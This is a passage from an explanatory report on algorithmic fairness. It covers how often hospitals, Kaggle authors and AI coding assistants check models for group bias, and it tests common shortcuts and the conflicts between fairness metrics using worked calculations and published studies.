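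Suppose one hospital calculates a sepsis model's error rates for each racial group and finds that it misses twice as many cases in one of them. A second runs the supplier's standard test on its own patients and files the report. At a third, a committee looks at some local results and agrees that nothing seems unfair. All three could say they had evaluated the model for bias, but only the first definitely compared subgroups. The survey also didn't ask what the evaluation found or whether anyone acted on it.

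The person answering may not know which of these happened. ONC asked that the survey be answered by whoever knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. But hospitals most often said a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%) were accountable for evaluating models, which may help explain why a fifth of respondents didn't know.

### Forty popular models from Kaggle

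Published code avoids the problem of vague answers. In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020), Biswas and Rajan tested 40 models from Kaggle, where people compete to build the best model for a dataset and share their code. They took the eight most upvoted suitable notebooks for each of five datasets. Each notebook needed at least five upvotes and a model with at least 65% accuracy. If a notebook contained several models, they used the one its author had judged best, or the most accurate if the author hadn't said.

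Biswas and Rajan then retrained each model ten times on different random splits of the data and averaged the results. The table gives the range across the eight models for four of the five datasets. They publish the disparate impact ratio as a logarithm, but the table shows the ratio itself. The table omits the fifth dataset, Home Credit, because the published ratio and parity gap can't both be right for five of the eight models.

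| Dataset and groups compared | Accuracy | Disparate impact ratio | Equal opportunity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, women and men | 69–76% | 0.86–1.00 | 0–8 |
| Adult census, non-white and white people | 85–87% | 0.52–0.61 | 4–10 |
| Bank marketing, younger and older clients | 88–91% | 1.15–2.30 | 0–9 |
| Titanic, men and women | 80–83% | 0.09–0.14 | 56–73 |

Biswas and Rajan conclude that all 40 models were unfair, but they count any value other than zero as bias. With a threshold of 0.8 for the disparate impact ratio, all eight German credit models would pass and all eight census models would fail.

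The census ratios are low partly because recorded incomes differed by race, so a perfect model would also have a ratio below 1. The gap of four to ten points in the true positive rate is harder to dismiss, because the models missed a larger share of the high earners who weren't white than of those who were.

The Titanic models, which predict who survived the 1912 shipwreck, have by far the largest gaps. Women survived much more often than men, and the models learned this. Nobody gains or loses anything from these predictions, so they add little to the case that popular models are unfair.

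The results also depend on which groups someone compares. Biswas and Rajan added up the sizes of their seven fairness measures across the eight census models and got 15.15 for sex and 8.56 for race. Adding unlike measures is crude, but someone who checked these models only for race would have missed the larger problem.

### When the fairest model approves everyone

One random forest German credit model looked almost perfectly fair, with a disparate impact ratio of about 1 and no equal opportunity gap. Its author had searched for the settings with the best recall. Another author used the same algorithm but searched for the best precision, and that model's disparate impact ratio was 0.90. Biswas and Rajan trace the difference to the choice of score. They say that aiming for recall reduced the number of true positives, although it should increase them.

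The published scores suggest a simpler explanation. The recall model had an accuracy of 0.687 and an F1 of 0.814. Suppose a model approves all of 1,000 applicants, of whom 687 are good risks. Then:

- Accuracy = 687 / 1,000 = 0.687
- F1 = (2 × 687) / (2 × 687 + 313) = 0.814

The match implies that the model approved nearly everyone. Approving everyone is the easiest way to get perfect recall, and it treats women and men identically, but it doesn't help a bank choose between applicants.

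The results were similar for the bank marketing data, where the models predicted which clients would open a savings deposit. The model with the ratio closest to 1 was right 87.5% of the time. After Biswas and Rajan applied a bias-reducing algorithm that left it predicting "yes" for almost nobody, it was still right 87.3% of the time. The original model was therefore barely more accurate than one that always predicts "no". Biswas and Rajan credit the original model's fairness to standardising the columns, which puts them on the same scale, but when a model gives most people the same answer, its predictions can't differ much between groups.

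Some of the fairer models were still useful. The most accurate models for the German credit and census data each had less total bias than five of the other seven models. Their authors had chosen them for performance and couldn't have known they were also relatively fair without checking.

### Changes whose effects the authors couldn't see

Two of the Home Credit models used the same algorithm, but only one gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. The ratio of positive predictions for women to those for men was about 0.50 without the extra weight and about 1.78 with it, so the gap reversed.

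The "balanced" setting is based on how often each outcome occurs, not on the numbers of men and women. It can widen or narrow the gap between groups, but only as a side effect. Biswas and Rajan nevertheless describe it as a way to control group fairness and say that it corrected an imbalance between men and women. Someone who chose the setting because "balanced" sounded fair would be making the same mistake as the interviewees who took balanced classes to mean balanced groups.

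Dropping a column that seems redundant can also affect fairness. One author removed years of education from the census data because another column already gave each person's highest qualification. That model gave similar people different predictions 3.6 times as often as a comparable model that kept the column. Its accuracy, the usual score, was only 0.4 points lower and so barely reflected the difference.

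Even authors who had checked might have been misled by a single random split, which on a small dataset could hide a gap of several points. Across the ten random splits, accuracy typically varied by one percentage point, while the equal opportunity gap varied by four.

Biswas and Rajan measured how fair the models were, but did not count how many authors had checked fairness themselves. To compare the models, they also replaced the authors' data preparation with their own, so their results leave out any harm or benefit from the original cleaning. Nobody has asked Kaggle authors to make their models fair. They compete on a score or write for other learners, and no real applicant depends on the result. Their code shows what models look like when performance is the goal, but a bank's data scientists may work differently.

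Research papers are another record of practice. *Artificial intelligence for patent ductus arteriosus*, a review of models for a heart condition in newborn babies, found that none of the studies it covered mentioned fairness, and many reported only AUC. The review covers one small field, and some researchers may have made checks they didn't write up.

### What AI assistants write by default

An assistant that compared groups without being asked could make up for a user who forgets to. The limited evidence so far suggests that assistants don't do this, but it doesn't cover the newest systems.

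Much of the research on bias in generated code defines bias more narrowly than as a gap between groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines it as the possibility that people with the same qualifications but different protected attributes get different results. A test for this misses proxies for those attributes, as do the tests people do by hand when they change one detail.

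Bui and colleagues tested ten language models and found that they used any given sensitive column about 88% of the time when training a model. When asked to make the same predictions with simple if-then rules, the language models used the sensitive columns only 59% of the time. An assistant may therefore be much more likely to use sensitive columns when it trains a model than its explicit rules suggest, and this is hard to notice because the training code contains no line such as "if race".

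The researchers also tried telling the assistants to behave differently. The table shows how often the training code used a sensitive column under four sets of instructions.

| Instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 71% | 99% |
| Avoid biased code | 86% | 74% | 83% | 97% |
| Don't use sensitive attributes | 57% | 38% | 59% | 91% |
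| Don't use race, sex, age and other named columns | 4% | 3% | 9% | 76% |

Naming the columns worked well for the three larger models. But the user must first identify the sensitive columns, a step that people without tools tend to skip. The instruction also achieves only fairness through unawareness, which couldn't have removed the disparity in the Retrograde loan data. An assistant that takes the instruction literally might also avoid using those columns for a subgroup check.

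Bui and colleagues checked 180 programs by hand and found no fairness techniques in any of them, even though half were written after an instruction to avoid sensitive attributes and think step by step. When the researchers asked for a more elaborate program, they specified that it should report accuracy, F1, precision, recall and AUC, which are all overall scores, like scikit-learn's defaults.

The set-up probably made the assistants look somewhat worse than they would in normal use. The researchers told them to write only code and, in most tests, limited the length of the answer, so an assistant that would usually have added a warning about race had nowhere to put it. The researchers also asked for only "useful" columns, and race can be useful for prediction. But the AI agents that Richter and colleagues tested had much more freedom to build and refine a model, and they didn't check fairness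 unprompted either.

The language models could recognise sensitive columns about as well in finished code that trained a model as in finished code that used if-then rules. Bui and colleagues therefore suggest an automatic check that warns the user before anyone uses the code. This would catch a race column left in by mistake, but someone would still have to run the model and compare its results across groups to find a gap between them.

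### Why the answers and the code disagree

Depending on whom researchers study and what they count, almost everyone checks for fairness or almost no one does.

| Who or what | What counts as attention to fairness | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 117 people with fairness experience (Ferrara and colleagues) | Had used some definition of fairness | 74% |
| US hospitals with predictive models, 2024 (ONC) | Evaluated at least one model for bias | 74% |
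| The same hospitals | Evaluated all or most models for bias | 57% |
| 26 practitioners (Boufaied and colleagues) | Team used explicit fairness metrics | 8% or 12% |
| 17 data scientists given no notices (Harrison and colleagues) | Calculated results by group | 0% |
| 180 AI-written programs (Bui and colleagues) | Used any fairness technique | 0% |

Much of the difference arises because having once used a definition of fairness is a much easier standard to meet than calculating results by group for the model at hand. The two figures of 74% also describe people chosen for their fairness experience and organisations that often have a committee for evaluating models. The data scientists in the Retrograde study had no such committee and no reason to think anyone cared about fairness.

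People may overstate what they do in surveys and interviews, while their code may not show every check they ran. A data scientist may delete a subgroup check after running it, or leave it out of a public notebook because the data are private. A search of the modellers' notebooks at a regulated lender would also miss any tests run by its separate fair lending unit.

None of these sources gives the share of working data scientists who choose a model without a fairness check. The experiments and generated code suggest that checks are rare when nobody asks for them, and the hospital survey suggests that organisations with formal oversight do at least some checking more often than not. A survey could estimate the share more accurately by asking for each group's error rates on a specific model, such as the last one the respondent deployed. This would make it easy to distinguish respondents who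 had checked, and could copy the numbers from a file, from those who had only talked about fairness.

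## Testing the rules of thumb by calculation and benchmark

Studies of students and practitioners found five shortcuts that people use instead of a fairness check: choosing the most accurate model, assuming that making a model fairer makes it less accurate, removing the protected column, keeping the default settings, and deleting incomplete rows. Each works only under some conditions, which makes skipping the check riskier. Calculations and benchmark results help to show what those conditions are.

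### Choosing the most accurate model

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, and better data can reduce mistakes in every group at once. Suppose the bank from the loan example buys applicants' rent payment records, which halve Model 1's mistakes in each group. Overall accuracy rises from 85.2% to 92.6%, and the equal opportunity gap falls from 40 points to 20.

But the records might mostly cover people in group A. If they halve the mistakes only for that group, overall accuracy still rises while the gap between the groups widens.

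| | Model 1 | Records help both groups | Records help only group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.2% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| True positive rate, group A | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| True positive rate, group B | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity gap, in points | 40 | 20 | 45 |

A rise in overall accuracy doesn't reveal which of these has happened, because overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size:

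Overall accuracy = 0.8 × accuracy for group A + 0.2 × accuracy for group B

For Model 1, that is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 74% = 85.2%. With these weights, a one-point gain in group A offsets a four-point loss in group B. If group B were only 5% of the applicants, it would offset a 19-point loss.

Models that are about equally accurate can still work differently or make different predictions, which is called model multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, prove that models must agree with each other as they approach the best possible predictor, but they argue that real models are a long way from that limit. More complex models are often more accurate, but they are also more sensitive to chance events in training, so two of them can disagree about more people than two simple ones would.

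The size of the difference in accuracy therefore matters. A bank that halves its model's mistakes has some reason to expect that group B will benefit, though it should check, but it has no such reason if it only chooses a model with 85.2% accuracy over one with 85.0%.

### Assuming that fairness costs accuracy

A sound mathematical argument supports this rule. If someone has found the most accurate of all possible models, any fairer model can at best match its accuracy. Trade-offs also occur in practice. In the COMPAS plot by Johnson and Brun, a fairer model was five points less accurate.

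However, data scientists rarely have the most accurate model possible, and many others may be about as accurate. This is called model multiplicity, and it undermines the assumption that machine learning finds a single solution, so that any fairer model must be less accurate. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) observe in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that people debating algorithms and discrimination often make this assumption.

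In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much retraining can change a model. They used census, employment and mortgage data and three common algorithms. Each time, they drew a sample of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on different random parts of it, and compared approval rates for white people and everyone else. The gap in approval rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The clearest exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points.

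That range covers thousands of models, so someone who retrains ten times will see less of it. But most of the benefit came early, and after about 60 models each new one improved the expected gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting the computing power for all of their roughly four million models would have cost about $165. They warn that lenders with far more data would probably see less variation and pay more per model.

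Proving that a search has gone on long enough is harder than stopping at the right time. Hays and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. After 60 models, a firm can be 95% confident that this chance is at most 11%. Without further assumptions, a firm whose best model has a gap of ten points can show only that one more attempt would narrow the gap by at most 1.1 points on average, though the real figure is probably much smaller.

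Searching through many models can also make the chosen one look fairer than it is. Suppose 60 models all have a true equal opportunity gap of ten points, and the bank tests each on a separate sample the size of its loan book. Since group B has only 80 repayers, each measured gap will typically be off by four or five points, and the smallest of the 60 will probably be close to zero by luck. Testing all the models on the same people reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the bank should check its chosen model on new data.

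### Four public programmes

A wide range of gaps doesn't guarantee that any of the models is fair. If the gaps run from 10 to 30 points, for example, none of them is small. In one project reported in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found a significant gap in every model they trained, so choosing among the models would not have been enough.

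That project was for Johnson County in Kansas, which wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador, and 1,000 requests for school funding on a US crowdfunding site. The first three were partnerships with government agencies, and the fourth used public data. All four programmes could help only a limited number of cases, so the researchers judged each model by its precision among the cases it selected. They judged fairness by comparing groups on recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reached.

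Before any adjustment, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail project, and the disparity in the student project was as large as 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off:

1. They ranked people by risk within each group.
2. They moved down each group's list until the programme reached the same share of people in need in every group, keeping the total at 500 (or whatever the programme could afford).
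3. They applied the resulting numbers for each group to a later set of people, whose outcomes the model had not seen.

This greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four projects. Across all the models in the first jail experiment, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

The researchers suspect that precision fell so little because the lists were short. Everyone near the cut-off was at high risk, so replacing someone just above it in one group with someone just below it in another changed little. If 20 people with a 48% chance of needing help replace 20 people with a 50% chance, the programme makes on average 0.4 fewer correct selections out of 500, which lowers precision by 0.08 percentage points. Precision could fall much more if a programme selects a large part of the population, or if the data predict one group's outcomes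 much less accurately.

Making a model fairer sometimes reduces its accuracy, but often so little that nobody should assume a loss without measuring it. The four projects are good counterexamples rather than a random sample, and they concern help for people in need. A bank that approves more than half of its applicants is in the less favourable situation the researchers describe.

### Whose accuracy counts

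The answer also depends on what counts as equally accurate, which matters in US discrimination law. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the last step of a disparate impact case, in which the person suing can point to an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. The bank's Model 2 looks like such an alternative to Model 1, if its two fewer correct decisions per 1,000 don't matter.

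*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. Model 2 does not meet it because it is three points less accurate for group A. Someone who accepts the first definition will say that Model 2 is fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, while someone who accepts the second will say that its fairness comes at the expense of accuracy for group A.

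US lenders now have less legal reason to search for such models. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Fair housing groups sued over the change in May (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*).

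### Removing the protected column

Removing the race column stops a model from using race directly, and sometimes the law requires it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, prohibits US lenders from considering race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The model may also predict repayment just as well from the remaining columns.

For the same reason, removing a feature such as gender may not change a model's predictions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite an example of two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone, although one appeared to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

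Proxies are hard to eliminate because weak ones can be combined into a strong one. Suppose a column identifies which of two equally large groups someone belongs to 70% of the time, and several such columns make unrelated errors. A guess based on the majority of three columns is right 78% of the time. With eleven columns, it is right 92% of the time, and deleting the two most obvious proxies only lowers the accuracy to 90%. Real columns overlap more, so adding one usually reveals less, but a lender may have hundreds.

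Including the protected column can even narrow a gap. Suppose a different bank's applicants follow the pattern described earlier, in which a short credit history signals risk in group A but not in group B:

| Applicant's record | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with no missed payments | 300 | 210 | 50 | 35 |
| Short | 100 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
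| Missed payments | 120 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

The bank approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. If the model doesn't use group membership, it refuses all 150 people with short histories, because only 65 of them (43%) would repay. Its true positive rate, the share of repayers it approves, is then 78% in group A (210 of 270) but only 39% in group B (35 of 90). If the model does use group membership, it also approves people in group B with short histories, 70% of whom would repay. This raises the true positive rate in group B to 78%, the same as in group A, and raises overall accuracy from 69% to 71%.

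A model with the group column could just as easily have learned to treat group B worse. Including race would have been risky in the Retrograde data, where race predicted the lender's past decisions. The example shows only that leaving a column out isn't automatically the fairer choice.

If the column records race, US law would normally bar a lender from using this solution, or from setting a separate cut-off for each group as Rodolfa and colleagues did. The lender could instead look for a column that explains the difference, such as rent payments or credit history from abroad, but these may also be proxies for race.

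A data scientist can remove a column from the model but keep it in a separate table, with an identifier linking each row to the model's data. They can then check subgroups later. Harrison and colleagues had to build this link into Retrograde because data scientists often discard demographic columns early and then overwrite the original data. Removing the column can be a reasonable way to follow a rule about inputs, but it is almost no evidence of how the model treats people.

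### Leaving the default settings alone

A library's developers didn't choose its default settings with this bank's applicants in mind, so there is no obvious reason the defaults would favour anyone. Using them also makes it harder for a data scientist to try many settings and report only the flattering result. Changing them without checking fairness may not help. The students who used scikit-learn alone ended up with models about as fair, on average, as models with the default settings.

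But a setting can apply to everyone and still affect small groups more. Ridge regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted columns, includes a penalty that keeps the weights small. Suppose one column marks a pattern that holds for *n* people and doesn't overlap with any other column. With a penalty of strength λ, the model keeps this share of the weight that the data alone would give the column:

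Share of weight kept = n / (n + λ)

If λ is 20, a pattern found in 400 people keeps 95% of its weight, but one found in 20 people keeps only half. If λ is 1, the default in scikit-learn, the pattern found in 20 people also keeps 95%. In this case the default weakens patterns in small groups less than a stronger penalty would, but a different setting or a noisier dataset could reverse the comparison.

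In experiments, only some settings affect fairness consistently. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) describes searches of up to four hours in which researchers tried different settings and recorded how unequal the resulting models' errors were across groups. They then trained small decision trees to distinguish settings that produced high bias from those that produced low bias. For one algorithm, whose settings match those of scikit-learn's logistic regression, the trees were right 90.9% to 96.8% of the time.

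The solver, the procedure that searches for the model's weights, appeared in 175 of the 180 trees and on all four datasets, though most users would regard it as a technical detail. The tolerance, which determines when the search stops, appeared in 53 trees. These counts measure how regularly a setting helped separate high bias from low, not how many people it affected. For support vector machines, another common algorithm, the researchers found no setting that consistently raised or lowered bias, because the effects depended on the task.

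Robles Herrera (2024), in *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, studied the settings of five algorithms and tried to predict a model's fairness from its settings alone. Tree-based methods predicted fairness much better than neural networks or support vector machines, and they remained reasonably accurate when the data came from a different time. These results indicate that settings affect fairness.

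Default settings don't determine a single model, because the random seed and the split between training and test data are still left to chance. Hays and colleagues used mostly default settings, and the approval gaps of their models still varied by about 20 points. The defaults are a reasonable place to start, but using them is no reason to expect a fair model.

### Deleting incomplete rows

If values are missing completely at random, deleting the incomplete rows changes the approval rates only by chance, because the remaining rows are a random sample of all the rows. Deletion also avoids inventing values, and a crude guess such as the average can mislead a model too.

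Some benchmark evidence even favours deletion. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed a large share of the values from three popular fairness datasets, sometimes at random and sometimes following a pattern, then compared deletion with simple ways of filling in the gaps. Models trained after deletion were the fairest on average, though the result depended on the algorithm. The pattern of missing values made no significant difference.

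Deleting incomplete records causes problems when the missing values are related to both the group and the outcome. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that deletion biases the results unless values are missing completely at random. In the earlier example, where half of the approved women had no income recorded, deletion cut women's approval rate in the data from 40% to 25%. If the lender also approved 40% of men and their records are complete, the disparate impact ratio in the data falls from 1 to 0.625. The lender approved women and men at the same rate but now appears to have preferred men, and a model trained on the remaining data will learn that preference.

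In general, if *a* is the true approval rate, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the shares of incomplete rows among approved and refused people, then:

Approval rate after deletion = a(1 − m₁) / [a(1 − m₁) + (1 − a)(1 − m₀)]

If half of the refused women's rows are incomplete too, the rate stays at 40%, although deletion removes half of the women. If only refused women have incomplete rows, the rate rises to 57%. Deletion can therefore make a group look worse, better or the same. An ordinary test won't reveal the mistake if the data scientist deletes the rows before setting aside the test data, because the test data will be distorted in the same way.

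Deleting incomplete rows does more damage when there are many columns. Suppose each of 50 columns has a 2% chance of being blank for someone in group A and a 5% chance for someone in group B, independently of the others. Then about 36% of group A's rows (0.98^50) and 8% of group B's (0.95^50) are complete. A dataset of 800 people from A and 200 from B shrinks to about 291 and 15, so group B's share falls from 20% to 5%. *Listwise Deletion in High Dimensions* (2021) proves that in very large datasets, deletion can eventually remove every row if all the columns have some gaps of their own and the number of columns grows fast enough.

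The benchmark result doesn't contradict this arithmetic, since it averages results from three datasets in which the researchers created the gaps themselves. Deletion may also have left so little data that the models became cruder and gave most people the same answer, which makes any model look fair. That is only a guess, but worth checking before treating deletion as a fairness method.

A data scientist can find out which case applies by calculating the share of incomplete rows among approved and refused people in each group. If the shares are small and similar, deleting those rows will probably do little harm. The model will still need a way to handle future applicants who leave a box blank, because the bank can't discard their applications.

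### Why fairness metrics conflict

After checking the groups, data scientists still have to choose a metric. When a model makes mistakes, some metrics can't all be equal across groups whose outcomes differ, because of a simple relationship between the numbers in the confusion matrix.

In a group of N people, *p* is the share who would repay, or the group's base rate. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is precision.

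1. There are pN people who would repay, so the number of repayers approved is TP = TPR × pN.
2. There are (1 − p)N people who would default, so the number of defaulters approved is FP = FPR × (1 − p)N.
3. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. Putting the first two lines into the third gives:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial or ideal cases such as a model that never makes a false positive.

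The bank's Model 2 has the same error rates in both groups. Base rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so precision has to differ. The last column shows the result if the bank required equal precision instead, while keeping the true positive rates equal.

| | Group A | Group B under Model 2 | Group B with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 85% | 85% | 85% |
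| False positive rate | 15% | 15% | 6.7% |
| Precision | 89% | 79% | 89% |

To make precision equal, the bank would have to approve eight of the 120 defaulters in group B instead of 18. A defaulter in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

With COMPAS, where a positive prediction means high risk, the base rate is the share who reoffend: 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed. If precision and true positive rates were both equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.63 times as high:

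(0.51 / 0.49) / (0.39 / 0.61) = 1.63

COMPAS had roughly equal precision for Black and white defendants, but its true positive rate was higher for Black defendants, which further raised the ratio of false positive rates. ProPublica found that this ratio was nearly two. Northpointe and ProPublica could therefore both be right about their numbers and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair. However, the identity uses recorded outcomes, so policing may account for part of the difference in base rates.

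Changing the cut-off doesn't remove the conflict, and neither does replacing yes-or-no predictions with probabilities. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar proof for scores. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated, meaning that among people given a score of 30%, 30% turn out to be positive cases, in each group. The average score in a group then equals its base rate, *p*. Suppose also that positive cases get an average score of *x* in both groups and negative cases get an average of *y*. Then for each group:

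p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Two groups with different values of *p* can satisfy this only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly.

Equal approval rates conflict with equal error rates too. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their approval rates is:

Approval gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

For Model 2, the approval gap is 0.70 × 20 points = 14 points. If the model improves while its error rates stay equal across groups, TPR − FPR grows and the gap widens, up to 20 points for a perfect model. Anyone who measures fairness by comparing approval rates will therefore judge the better model to be less fair.

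### How much the conflict matters in practice

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need metrics to be exactly equal. If practitioners can accept small differences, many combinations of error rates and precision become possible, even when base rates differ moderately. The researchers found models with such combinations in experiments on five real datasets, and found more of them when there were fewer loans or places to give out.

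The loan example supports their point, up to a limit. If group B's base rate were 50% instead of 40%, and the error rates stayed the same in both groups, precision would be 89.5% for group A and 85% for group B, a difference of 4.5 points. Someone willing to accept a five-point difference could call the model fair on all three measures. With the original base rate of 40%, the difference is more than ten points.

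Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a method that adjusts a model's decisions to keep three conflicting metrics as close to equal across groups as possible. It improved fairness on these metrics together, with little loss of performance. Teams that look at only one metric because they believe they can't improve the others may therefore be giving up too early.

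Someone has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. In a programme that serves 10,000 deserving people in each group, a gap of five points in the true positive rate means 500 more of them miss out in one group than in the other. When the metrics can't all come within the limit, someone also has to decide which matters most.

A toolkit can't make that decision for its user, because the same confusion matrix can describe very different situations. When a programme offers help, as in the four public projects, Rodolfa and colleagues worry most about missing people in need, so they compare true positive rates. When a prediction leads to punishment, such as being denied bail, they consider false positives a more likely concern. A school that selects pupils for extra tutoring and a court that selects defendants for detention could have identical confusion matrices, even though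 a false positive gives a pupil an unneeded lesson but keeps a defendant in jail.
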